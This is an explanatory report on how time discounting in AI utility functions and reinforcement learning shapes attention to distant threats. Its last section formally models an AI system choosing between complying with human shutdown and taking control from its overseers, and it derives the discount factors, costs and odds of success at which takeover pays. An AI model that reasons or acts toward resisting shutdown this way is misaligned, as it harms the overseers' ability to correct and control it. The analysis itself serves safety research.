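# Time discounting in AI utility functions and attention to long-term threats

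## Discount functions and the weight of a future event

Time discounting means giving a benefit or a harm less weight the later it happens. Economists have modelled choice this way since the 1930s, and designers of artificial agents use the same mathematics to specify what an agent should maximise. The agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and a discount function, which sets how much the outcome counts given its delay or date.

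An AI system that discounts the future might have to choose between helping to prevent a catastrophe a hundred years away and putting the same effort into something that will happen next week. Under the most common kind of discounting, the calculation tends to favor ignoring the catastrophe. But two formulas that give almost the same weights over ten years can differ by a factor of ninety over a century, and changing the length of a time step can make a far larger difference. Engineers also usually put discounting into the procedure that trains a system, which leaves open what the trained system itself values.

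### The discounted-utility model

The model goes back to a five-page article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility", which the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. In its modern form an agent ranks its possible plans by a weighted sum:

U = u(0) + D(1) × u(1) + D(2) × u(2) + …

Here u(n) is the utility that the agent expects n time steps from now, and D(n) is the discount function, which gives the present a weight of 1. Samuelson worked in continuous time. He multiplied the utility of income at time t by e^(−πt), where π is a constant discount rate, and integrated over the whole period.

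He did not offer this as a theory of how anyone ought to choose. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted a way to measure utility and reached the discounted sum as a step towards it. He assumed a constant rate "for simplicity", and he called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such an integral. Economists adopted the model almost at once all the same. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, put its success down largely to its simplicity and its likeness to the formula for compound interest. So the constant rate, now the default in AI as well, owes a good deal to convenience. (It does have one strong argument on its side: an agent that discounts at a constant rate and learns nothing new never wants to change its plan.)

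Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. A weight of one in a thousand therefore has no meaning until we know what else the agent could do with its effort. The same weights apply to gains and to losses, including threats, whereas Frederick and colleagues report many studies in which people discounted losses at a lower rate than gains. In many of these studies, a substantial proportion of subjects preferred to take a loss immediately rather than delay it. An AI system with a single discount function would not have this asymmetry unless someone built it in.

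An agent may discount a future event for different reasons. An agent with a pure time preference gives the event less weight only because it is later. Even a perfectly patient agent has a reason to give an event less weight if it may not survive until then. Opportunity cost is another reason, because resources committed today to a distant event could have earned a return in the meantime. Frederick and colleagues distinguish "time discounting", which covers any reason to care less about a later consequence, from "time preference", which is a preference for sooner utility over later utility. The formula does not separate these reasons, so one number can represent impatience, mortality, an interest rate, or a mixture of these.

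### Five discount functions

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets out the discounting rules that designers of agents commonly use. In the list below, n is the delay in time steps.

| Discounting | Weight of an event | Do the weights add up to a finite total? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γⁿ, with γ between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + k × n), with k above 0 | No |
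| Constant horizon | 1 if n is less than H, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if the event comes before date m, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| None | 1 at every delay | No |

In geometric discounting, the weight is multiplied at every step by the same number γ (gamma), called the discount factor. The half-life is the delay at which the weight reaches one half. When time is continuous, this is usually called exponential discounting. Lattimore and Hutter interpret it in two ways besides impatience: the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards, or it faces a fixed rate of interest.

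In hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Someone who discounts this way gives next year much less weight than today, but gives year 101 almost the same weight as year 100. In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed the form shown in the table.

The two cut-off rules treat a slow threat differently. With a constant horizon, the cut-off is always H years from the present, so it moves forward as time passes. If H is fifty years, a disaster a century away has no weight today but gets full weight once it is less than fifty years away. With a fixed lifetime, the cut-off is a set calendar date. If that date is 2050, a disaster in 2126 never has any weight.

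Lattimore and Hutter describe the argument that an agent needs no separate discount function because its model of the world can already include reasons to act quickly. If an opportunity may lapse, that possibility alone lowers its expected utility. Without discounting, however, the sum of utilities may be infinite unless the environment keeps it finite.

The choice between geometric and hyperbolic discounting matters most for distant events. The table below compares two functions that give the same weight to an event ten years away.

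| Delay | Geometric, half-life of 10 years | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 years | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 100 years | about 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 years | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.0099 |

Over the first decade the two agents are hard to tell apart, and the hyperbolic one is if anything slightly less patient. They diverge later because the geometric weight falls by 6.7% every year, while the hyperbolic weight falls at 10% a year at first, 5% by year ten and less than 1% by year 100. A disaster a century away that destroys a million units of utility therefore counts as about 980 units for the geometric agent and about 91,000 for the hyperbolic one. A disaster a thousand years away would have to destroy more than 10³⁰ units for the geometric agent to count it as one unit.

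There is little evidence that human discounting has the long tail of a hyperbola. Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would want later in place of $15 now, and Frederick and colleagues calculate that the median answers imply annual discount rates of 345% over a month, 120% over a year and 19% over ten years. But among studies with average horizons longer than a year, they found no sign that rates kept falling, and the correlation between time horizon and discount factor was almost exactly zero. Extending a hyperbola to a thousand years is therefore a long extrapolation from short delays. A designer can still give an agent a hyperbolic discount function, but this evidence doesn't justify defending it as a copy of how people weigh the distant future.

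Under some other discount functions, an agent looks further ahead as it ages. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) includes power discounting, where the weight of an event at time t is t^(−β), with β greater than 1 and t measured from the agent's start. With β = 2, an agent that has run for one year has 99% of its remaining weight in the next 99 years. After ten years, the same share covers roughly the next 990. Discounting therefore makes an agent short-sighted only when the weight falls fast and keeps falling at the same rate.

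### Why reinforcement learning discounts

Most of the AI literature on discounting concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the return, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, as the next reward plus γ times the one after it plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The chapter calls γ the discount rate, but economists use that term for the proportional loss of weight per period. The agent is "myopic" at γ = 0, counting only the next reward, and becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1.

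The main reason for discounting is technical. Many tasks have no natural end, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity. A reward of 2 at every step does too, which leaves the agent no way to prefer the better plan. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the rewards stay within fixed limits, the sum is finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. With a half-life of ten years and one step a year, the entire future counts as much as about fifteen years at full weight. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) presents discounting as a way to avoid sums that may diverge.

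Discounting also makes learning easier. The return from any moment equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the moment after, so learning algorithms can estimate the value of one situation from the value of its successors. Any error in the successor's value is multiplied by γ in the new estimate, so repeated updates shrink it when γ is below 1. Leike cites a guaranteed limit, for a standard class of environments, on how many steps a learning algorithm may spend performing noticeably worse than the best policy. The limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to give later rewards more weight makes it a thousand times larger.

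None of these reasons is a judgement that later events have less value. An engineer who picks a discount factor of 0.99 usually does so because the learning works with that number.

An objective without discounting can still leave out distant events. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows γ = 1, meaning no discounting, when a task divides into episodes that are certain to end, such as plays of a game. Rewards after an episode ends are zero by definition. An undiscounted objective over one-hour episodes therefore works like a fixed lifetime of one hour and gives no weight to a catastrophe next year.

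### From steps to calendar time

A discount factor of 0.99 sounds patient. Whether it is depends on the length of a step.

The usual measure is the effective horizon, which Leike defines as the smallest number of steps after which the share of total weight still to come is no greater than a chosen small fraction ε. For geometric discounting, the share after n steps is γⁿ, the same as the weight of a single event n steps away, so the horizon is ln ε / ln γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, it is about 458 steps. Plain hyperbolic discounting has no effective horizon because the weights beyond any date add up to infinity. Raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 makes the total finite and keeps much of the long tail.

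At one step a second, 458 steps take less than eight minutes. At one step a day they take fifteen months, and at one step a year more than four and a half centuries. A threat a hundred years away has a weight of 0.37 for the agent that steps once a year and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for the agent that steps once a day. For the agent that steps once a second, the weight has more than thirteen million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. For this last agent to give the event half of its undiscounted weight, γ would have to be about 0.99999999978.

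A step may not have a fixed length. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows steps to be successive stages of decision, however far apart in real time. An agent that discounts by 0.99 per decision and makes only ten decisions in a century gives the end of that century a weight of 0.90. If the same agent made thousands of decisions in that time, it would give the end of the century almost no weight. A discount factor is therefore evidence about an AI system's attitude to the year 2100 only when accompanied by the step length and an explanation of what happens when the system is idle.

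One example is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) converts the system's discount factor, γ, into a horizon in game time with the formula H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. A discount factor of 0.9993 gave a horizon of about 180 seconds. This horizon is shorter than the one given by the 1% definition, because an event at H still has 37% of its weight and the 1% mark is about 4.6 times as far away. Another paper on the system, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), gives the discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. By the same formula, the horizon is fourteen minutes and the 1% mark is a little over an hour away.

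The average game lasts about forty minutes. At the opening, a victory forty minutes away has a weight of about 6% under the larger discount factor γ and a few millionths under the smaller one, although the two values differ by less than one part in a thousand.

### The training objective and what the system values

A discount factor can appear in two different places, so concluding that OpenAI Five gave weight only to the next few minutes requires an argument.

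Lamont and colleagues tested the effect of the discount factor, γ, on a planning agent that knew its environment perfectly and searched for the plan with the highest discounted reward. At each step the agent could take 4 units immediately or follow another course that paid 1,000 units after six steps. They varied γ from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.4 and below, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 units in 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always waited for the large reward and collected 33,000. At 0.5 its choices were inconsistent, probably because its search was only approximate. γ is part of what this agent values, because the program multiplies by γ whenever it compares plans, so changing γ can change the next decision.

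For a trained neural network, by contrast, γ is part of the learning algorithm, where it sets how much credit an action receives for later rewards. After training, the network can turn observations into actions without using γ. Any weight it gives to later events is part of the behavior it has learned. That behavior will probably resemble the original discount function in situations like those in training, but it may differ in new ones.

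OpenAI's researchers took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training with longer horizons, the longest between six and twelve minutes. Its win rate rose, with diminishing returns at the longest horizons. The discount factor used in training therefore affects behaviour, but a network trained with several horizons has no single γ of its own.

The system's style of play is harder to interpret. Early in training, it sought large group fights and neglected to gather resources for later. More skilled versions gathered resources when they were behind. Even the final agent tended to use resources, and abilities that take a long time to recharge, more readily than human players, who often save them for a better opportunity. This could result from a short training horizon. It could equally be good judgement about when to use them, since the system reached superhuman strength.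 The style of play alone is not enough to tell which.

Rewards for intermediate successes complicate matters further. The researchers used a shaped reward function, which rewards progress towards winning as well as winning itself. A system trained this way can take actions that help it win much later, even though the rewards that shaped each action came soon after it. One observer might say that the system values victory, and another that it values towers and territory. Both descriptions predict much the same moves in ordinary games, and their predictions differ only when progress conflicts with victory.

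The gap between the discount factor used in training and the weight a system gives to future events is widest when the system produces plans and advice instead of moves in a game. Suppose an AI system drafts a programme of flood defences for a coastal city and a grader scores the draft a minute later. The discount factor, γ, applies to that minute. The weight the draft gives to a flood in 2100 depends on what the grader rewards. A grader who marks down drafts that neglect the year 2100 can teach the system to attend to it with any value of γ, even zero.

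## When a discounting agent acts against a slow threat

Suppose an agent does use its discount function to choose between plans, and it faces a slow threat, such as a rising sea that will overtop a city's defences decades from now. The agent can pay to prevent the flood or do nothing. Under geometric discounting, it will not pay if the flood is further away than a certain cutoff, which depends much more on the discount rate than on the size of the flood.

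### The response window

Suppose the threat causes a loss of utility L with probability p after T years, and the agent must give up utility c to prevent it. The agent discounts at a constant rate r, so it gives an event T years away a weight of e^(−rT). The derivation is original to this report and uses only the discounted-utility model and a logarithm.

1. If the agent does nothing, the expected loss is pL. It comes after T years, so today it counts as pL × e^(−rT).
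2. Prevention is worth its cost when c < pL × e^(−rT).
3. Multiplying both sides by e^(rT) and dividing by c gives e^(rT) < pL/c.
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by r gives T < ln(pL/c)/r.

The right-hand side is the response window, the longest delay at which preventing the threat is still worthwhile for the agent. If a measure only makes the loss less likely, p is the reduction in its probability.

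The formula is easier to use with half-lives. The window equals the half-life multiplied by the number of times you can halve the expected loss, pL, before it falls to the cost, c. If pL is 1,000 times c, the window is about ten half-lives.

| Expected loss ÷ cost | Half-life of 1 year | Half-life of 10 years | Half-life of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 33 years | 332 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 100 years | 997 years |
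| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 199 years | 1,993 years |

Making the loss a thousand times larger adds only about ten half-lives to the window, whereas making the half-life ten times longer makes the window ten times longer. An agent with a half-life of one year would act to prevent a loss a century away only if the expected loss were at least about 10³⁰ times the cost of prevention. The probability of the loss affects the window in the same way as its size. If new evidence cuts the chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the window of an agent with a ten-year half-life shrinks by about 33 years.

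This insensitivity to the stakes comes from geometric discounting. With hyperbolic discounting, the condition becomes pL/c > 1 + kT, so the window is (pL/c − 1)/k and grows almost in proportion to the stakes. If k is 0.1 a year and pL/c is 1,000, the window is 9,990 years, compared with about 100 years for a geometric agent that gives the same weight to outcomes ten years away. At the opposite extreme, a constant-horizon agent's window never extends past H, however large the loss.

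### Lead time

The response window does not determine when the agent acts, because prevention may be able to wait. Suppose a sea wall takes thirty years to build and the agent must commit the whole cost at the start. To work, prevention must then begin at least thirty years before the flood, and this minimum period is called the lead time.

If the lead time is shorter than the window, the agent eventually acts. It usually waits until the last possible date, even after the flood has come inside the window, because the same cost counts for less when the agent pays it later. If the lead time is longer than the window, the agent never acts. While there is still time to build the wall, the flood is too far away to justify the cost, and by the time the flood is close enough, it is too late to build.

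With stakes of 1,000 to 1, an agent with a ten-year half-life has a window of 100 years and starts the wall thirty years before the flood. An agent with a two-year half-life has a window of twenty years and never starts it. A century before the flood, neither agent is building, so an observer could not tell them apart by their actions. How far away the flood is now doesn't affect whether either agent eventually builds the wall.

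Real deadlines are less exact, and a wall begun at the last moment has no margin for error. Discounting causes little delay when the stakes are large and the threat is well inside the agent's window, but it causes much more near the edge. Thirty years before the flood, the agent with the ten-year half-life still counts the expected loss as 125 times the cost. Waiting another year would lower the discounted cost by 6.7%, which doesn't justify the wait if the chance of missing the deadline during that year exceeds about 0.05%. But if the discounted loss is only 1.1 times the cost, the same agent would accept up to a 40% chance of missing the deadline in order to pay a year later.

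All this assumes that the agent keeps to its plan. An agent with hyperbolic discounting may also postpone prevention because its preferences change as the planned date approaches.

### Competition between two threats

An agent with limited resources has to rank threats as well as judge each one. Suppose two threats are equally likely, but one would cause a loss of 100 in two years and the other a loss of 10,000 in sixty years. Because their probabilities are equal, we can rank them by their discounted losses alone.

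| Half-life | Loss of 100 in 2 years | Loss of 10,000 in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 76 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 87 | 156 |
| 20 years | 93 | 1,250 |

The later loss is a hundred times larger and comes 58 years after the earlier one. The two count equally if the weight halves 6.64 times over that gap, because 2 to the power 6.64 is about 100. This gives a half-life of about 8.7 years. An agent ranks the near threat first unless its half-life is longer than that.

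An agent may still act against a threat it ranks second. If both losses are certain and preventing either one means giving up one unit, the agent with the five-year half-life should still prevent the distant loss, which it counts as 2.4 units. Preventing that loss stops being worthwhile only if the half-life is below about 4.5 years. Between 4.5 and 8.7 years, the agent deals with the near threat first but prevents both losses if it can.

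But the agent may never have the resources for both. Suppose that there is always another loss of 100 about two years away, and that the agent can work on only one threat at a time. For the agent with the five-year half-life, the loss of 10,000 has a response window of 66 years when considered alone. When it competes with the smaller losses, the agent does not rank it first until it is 35 years away. If prevention takes forty years, the agent never begins, although at every moment it would have been willing to spend the one unit. The cost c in the response window therefore has to include what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere. For a busy system, this opportunity cost may matter more than the price of the sea wall.

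### Rising costs and growing threats

So far the cost of prevention has stayed the same while the agent waited, but many problems become more expensive to solve over time. An invasive plant that is cheap to clear from one field may be impossible to clear once it has spread across a country.

If the cost of acting against the threat grows at a constant rate, waiting raises the cost the agent will eventually pay but lowers the weight of that payment. Waiting is rational as long as the lead time allows it and the cost takes longer to double than the half-life of the discount function. For an agent with a half-life of ten years, the break-even growth rate is 7.2% a year. If the cost rises by 3% a year, waiting twenty years multiplies it by 1.8 but cuts its weight to a quarter, so the discounted cost is 45% of today's. If the cost rises by 10% a year, the discounted cost after twenty years is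 168% of today's, so the agent does better to act at once. An agent with a half-life of one year would wait unless the cost doubled every year.

If the cost of preventing a threat doubles in less time than the discounting half-life, an agent that doesn't find prevention worthwhile today never will. The agent gives the flood more weight each year as it gets closer, but the price of the wall rises faster.

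The damage can grow too. Suppose the harm from a contaminated aquifer increases by 5% for every year the contamination spreads before reaching the city's wells. This growth offsets most of the discounting. With a ten-year half-life and stakes of 1,000 to 1 if the contamination arrived today, the response window lengthens from 100 years to about 340. If the harm grows by 8% a year, it outpaces the discounting, and the threat counts for more the later it arrives. Economists make the same adjustment for the number of people affected. Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that constant population growth lowers the discount rate by the rate of growth. Nothing grows at a constant rate forever, though, and the window reaches 340 years only if the growth lasts that long.

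Even quite an impatient agent may respond early to a slow threat if the threat is easy to stop now and soon won't be. A discounting agent has the most trouble with threats that have a long lead time and take a steady amount of effort to stop, because it has no reason to hurry until it is too late.

### Three senses of attention

In the claim that discounting turns an AI system's attention towards near-term targets, "attention" can mean how much planning the system devotes to a threat, how much weight the threat has in its decisions, or what action it takes. One of these often changes without the others.

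Observers can misjudge how much weight an agent gives a distant threat if they look only at what it builds. The agent that will begin its sea wall in seventy years has built nothing yet, but it already counts the flood in its plans and can give it considerable weight. An agent with a half-life of one year might build the wall because it expects storms next winter, even though it gives the distant flood almost no weight. The wall would then keep the city safe in 2100 as well.

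A discounting agent can have good reason to investigate a threat that is not yet worth preventing, because planning effort often costs much less than prevention. Imagine a threat 120 years away that the agent must tackle now or never. The threat has a 1% chance of being real, and if real it will cause a loss 100,000 times the cost of prevention. The ratio pL/c is 1,000, so for an agent with a ten-year half-life the threat lies outside the 100-year window and prevention is not worth its cost. Now suppose a study could establish at once whether the threat is real. If it is, the discounted loss is 24.4 times the cost of prevention, so prevention is worthwhile. The study is therefore worth up to 1% of the net gain, or about 0.23 times the cost of prevention.

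Heavy enough discounting also discourages investigation, because the effort of gathering information comes now and the benefit comes later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two kinds of simulated agent in small tasks where they can make observations before committing themselves. One kind plans only for reward, and the other also values reducing its uncertainty. With a discount factor of 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in a diagnosis task and 22 in a bandit task. At 0.9 this advantage disappeared, and both kinds of agent made about six observations in the diagnosis task and two in the bandit task. In a third task, with a single observation action, both succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor tested. Heavier discounting therefore hurt performance where the agent needed several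 observations before they became useful. Working out whether a slow threat is real usually requires several observations too, but a result about a handful of steps in a toy problem is weak evidence of how an AI system would plan a century of climate research.

### Short-sightedness from limited computation

An agent may also neglect distant events because it can't work out what will happen. Some people have argued that limited computing power makes every agent discount the future, using chess as an example. A weak chess program seems to prefer short-term gains because it examines only positions a few moves ahead and scores them with a crude formula. It falls for sacrifices, where the opponent gives up a piece now to win later, and misses chances to make its own. With more computing power, it looks further ahead and stops making these mistakes.

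The objection is that the aim in chess is to win, and a win after fifty moves can be worth as much as a win after five. The program's formula is supposed to estimate who will win the whole game, so when the program takes a pawn and loses, it has made a bad estimate but still has the same goal. An agent short of computing power can also use a rougher method that covers a longer period, instead of stopping at a fixed depth. For example, it can conclude that a city below sea level will flood without simulating every day until 2100. The reply is that rough methods also have limits, and that any agent with a fixed amount of computing power must give up some depth, breadth or accuracy.

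I think the objection is right about values and the original argument is right about much of the behaviour, at least where the agent plans by searching.

Planning further ahead takes much more computation. With ten options at each step, a program that can examine a million sequences can plan six steps ahead, and one that can examine a billion can plan nine. *Human irrationality* (2021) models the two causes of short-sightedness separately in simulated people. Some have a lower discount factor. Others give equal weight to every reward within a fixed number of steps and none to later rewards, because their calculation stops there. This limit on planning produces the same behaviour as a constant-horizon discount function.

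Both causes can operate in one agent. Lamont and colleagues' planning agent made inconsistent choices at γ = 0.5. They attributed this to its search looking only ten steps ahead, which was sometimes too short to include two rounds of waiting for the larger reward.

Forecasting errors can produce a similar effect without any cut-off. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider a perfectly patient agent who estimates the value of future events from noisy mental simulations. The agent knows the simulations are unreliable, so it moves each estimate towards the average for events of that type. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent gives the simulation a weight of 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise in one period divided by the variance of the events. This is the hyperbolic discount function, although the agent has no preference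 for earlier events.

Discounting makes a harm look smaller but never turns it into a benefit, whereas the agent in this model can mistake a distant harm for a benefit. This is because it moves its estimates towards the average, which may not be zero. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, the average event is worth 1 and the event in question is worth −1. With α = 0.1, the agent's estimate is on average 0 when the event is ten periods away and positive when it is further off. A patient agent that expects things to go well could therefore miss a distant disaster, while one that expects things to go badly would predict disasters that were not coming.

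More computing power, better information or more experience should make the badly informed agent act more patiently. None of these would lengthen a discounting agent's half-life, and they might make it better at pursuing near-term gains. Comparing a system's choices before and after it has had more time to think therefore gives some evidence of whether it is badly informed or discounts the future. The evidence isn't conclusive, because longer thought can also uncover near-term opportunities.

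Discounting also affects how far ahead a planner needs to compute. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, limit planning to the delay beyond which the remaining discounted rewards total no more than a chosen error ε. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, a planner can stop after about 916 steps. Making the largest reward 1,000 times bigger adds 687 steps, which is also the response window at that discount factor for stakes of 1,000 to 1. The planning horizon and the response window both grow with the logarithm of the stakes.

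The running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with this depth. Newer methods reduce this growth but don't eliminate it. The guarantee in *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) requires a number of samples that grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ)⁷, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the number by about ten million. This is an upper limit, and a real planner may need far fewer samples, but it shows why an engineer might choose a short horizon even for a system whose users care about the long term. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) describes earlier work showing that the best discount factor for planning can differ from the one used to evaluate the results.

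A shorter horizon can improve decisions when the agent's model of the world is poor, because errors accumulate as it looks further ahead. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) analyses this as a trade-off between the bias from ignoring later rewards and the variance from relying on limited data. It also points out that a handful of situations may be the only reason a problem requires a very high discount factor. A slow threat could easily be one of these situations, and an engineer who tuned the horizon on everyday performance would then have little reason to notice that it was too short.

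### Comparisons that do not depend on the discount rate

Discounting changes a ranking when the options affect different dates, but in some choices about the distant future the options affect the same dates. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. An improvement that makes every future moment 1% better multiplies the whole area by 1.01. Reducing a near-term risk of extinction so that the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected area by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. The risk reduction is therefore better, whether humanity lasts for a thousand years or a billion, because both options multiply the same area.

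Ord does not discount for time, but the same reasoning works with discounting. A discount function changes the area under the curve, but each action still multiplies whatever area is left. The discount rate therefore cancels when two actions are compared, just as the length of the future did. An agent that discounts with a half-life of ten years and an agent with no time preference would agree that the 1.25% gain beats the 1% gain, though they might disagree about whether either is worth pursuing.

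Jones obtains this result in a model of whether to use an AI technology that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. Growth and extinction affect the same infinite future, so the discount rate drops out. Society should keep using the technology until the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about 6. With growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1%, the ratio is 10, so society should continue for a while. With a risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, so it should stop at once. He calls these illustrative risk figures "completely made up". A more patient society would make the same choice in both cases.

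The cancellation depends on the model's assumption that all the growth and all the risk come immediately. In Jones's second model, the benefits arrive at different times, so the discount rate matters again. AI makes consumption infinite at once, while the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. With a moderately high aversion to risk, society should accept a 7.1% chance of extinction at his baseline discount rate, but only 3.1% at a lower rate, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate by the same amount raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives are worth much more to a society that values the distant future. Caring more about the future can therefore make an agent either more or less cautious.

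Because of this cancellation, discounting can lower the priority of distant threats without changing their order relative to each other, provided that they strike at the same time. If two threats could each end civilisation in 2100, an agent with any discount function should prefer the measure that removes more probability per unit of cost. If the dates differ, they can affect the order. A geometric agent choosing whether to prevent a loss of 100 in 1,002 years or a loss of 10,000 in 1,060 years prefers to prevent the larger loss only if its discounting half-life is longer than 8.7 years. The threshold is the same when the losses are 2 and 60 years away, because only the 58-year gap matters. For a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 a year, the discount factor for the later loss is 17% of that for the earlier one when they are 2 and 60 years away, and about 95% when both are a thousand years further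 off.

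## Threats to the agent itself, from shutdown and from rivals

Unlike a flood in 2100, which threatens something the agent values, shutdown threatens the agent itself and can come at any moment. The people who control the off switch may therefore be the nearest threat an AI system faces. In the simplest models, discounting mostly makes a system less inclined to act against these people, because taking control away from humans has immediate downsides and most of the benefit comes later. You might expect the opposite if discounting turns a system towards near-term targets.

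### The price of removing human control

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an advanced AI system that earns a reward r at every step while it runs. At each step, its human overseers permanently shut it down with probability p. The system can keep working under that risk, or it can take control from its overseers at a one-time cost C. Takeover always succeeds, and afterward nobody can shut the system down. The system has no objection to harming people beyond the practical cost C. Saklakov calls such a system misaligned and represents an aligned one by making C so large that takeover is never worthwhile.

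The two options have these values:

1. If the system complies, it is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so the reward at that step counts today as r × γ^t × (1 − p)^t. Adding up all the steps gives r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).
2. If the system takes control at once, it pays C, earns nothing during that step and then collects r at every later step. The total is γr/(1 − γ) − C.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, takeover is worth 99r − C and compliance 50.25r, where r is the reward per step and C is the loss incurred by taking over. Takeover is therefore the better choice if C is less than 48.75r. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same chance of shutdown, takeover is worth 9r − C and compliance about 9.17r, so the agent complies even if C is zero.

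The less patient system turns down the escape from shutdown because it earns nothing during the step in which it takes control. Its future is worth 10r without the risk of shutdown and 9.17r with it, so removing the risk gains 0.83r, which is less than the r it loses in that step.

The discount factor at which the system is indifferent, when C is zero, takes four lines to find:

1. Set the two values equal and cancel r: γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).
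2. Multiply out and rearrange: (1 − γ)² = pγ².
3. Take square roots: 1 − γ = γ√p.
4. Solve for γ: γ* = 1/(1 + √p).

Saklakov's Lemma 1 gives the threshold as (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which equals 1/(1 + √p) because 1 − p = (1 − √p)(1 + √p). His Lemma 2 concerns the highest cost at which takeover is worthwhile, and setting that cost to zero gives the same threshold. For p = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.91.

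A high risk of shutdown can push even an impatient system into takeover. If the chance of shutdown per step is 0.25, any system with a discount factor above 0.67 has a reason to take over. If the chance is 0.0001, the discount factor must be above 0.99. A system with discount factor γ will tolerate a risk of up to ((1 − γ)/γ)² per step, which is about 1.2% when γ is 0.9. Overseers who raised the chance of shutdown from 1% to 2% as a precaution would give that system a new reason to rebel, provided that it lost only the missed step by taking over. At a discount factor of 0.5 or below, no risk of shutdown is high enough to give the system a reason to take over.

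### The length of a step

The threshold at zero cost depends on how finely the model divides time. The system with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1% chance of shutdown complies when each step lasts a year. In monthly steps, with the same annual discounting and annual risk, its discount factor is 0.991 and its shutdown risk is 0.084%. Takeover is then worth about 113 months of reward and compliance 104, so the system rebels. The only change is that a takeover interrupts its work for a month instead of a year.

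Measuring everything in calendar time is safer. Suppose the system earns reward at a steady rate, faces a constant hazard rate h of shutdown and discounts at a constant rate ρ. Removing the hazard is worth h/(ρ(ρ + h)) years of reward. The table shows how long the system's discounting half-life must be for takeover to gain it more reward than it loses, including any loss from interrupting its work.

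| Cost of takeover | Hazard rate 0.01 a year | Hazard rate 0.1 a year | Hazard rate 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years of reward | 2.2 years | 0.73 years | 0.26 years |
| 1 year of reward | 7.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 years of reward | 26 years | 11 years | 7.6 years |

A hazard rate of 1 a year means a 63% chance of shutdown within the year. Even at that risk, a system with a discounting half-life of a few months would rebel only if takeover required little sacrifice, because its whole future is worth little to it now. Under geometric discounting, all the reward a system could ever earn at a steady rate is worth about 1.44 half-lives of reward today, so it would never give up more than that to survive. If takeover required giving up ten years' worth of reward today, a system with a half-life below 6.9 years would rather accept certain and immediate shutdown.

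### Takeovers that can fail, or wait

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, that the risk of shutdown never changes and that the system acts at once or not at all. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made takeover easier or more likely to succeed. Each assumption affects how much the discount factor matters.

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q and failure means immediate shutdown. The value of attempting takeover is then qγr/(1 − γ) − C. With a 1% risk of shutdown per step and C at zero, a system with a discount factor of 0.95 needs an 88% chance of success before it will try. At 0.99 it needs 51%, and at 0.999 only 9%. A very patient system will try even at poor odds, because success brings an extremely long future and without it the system will almost certainly be shut down at some point. Heavier discounting therefore protects the overseers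 by lowering the largest C the system will accept and raising the chance of success it requires.

Compliance is also worth more if the risk of shutdown is temporary. If the 1% chance applies only for the first fifty steps, as it might during a trial period, compliance is worth 68.5r to a system with a discount factor of 0.99. The most reward the system would give up to take over then falls from 48.75 steps' worth to about 31. Overseers could lower this limit further by making shutdown less likely after good behaviour, which the model does not include.

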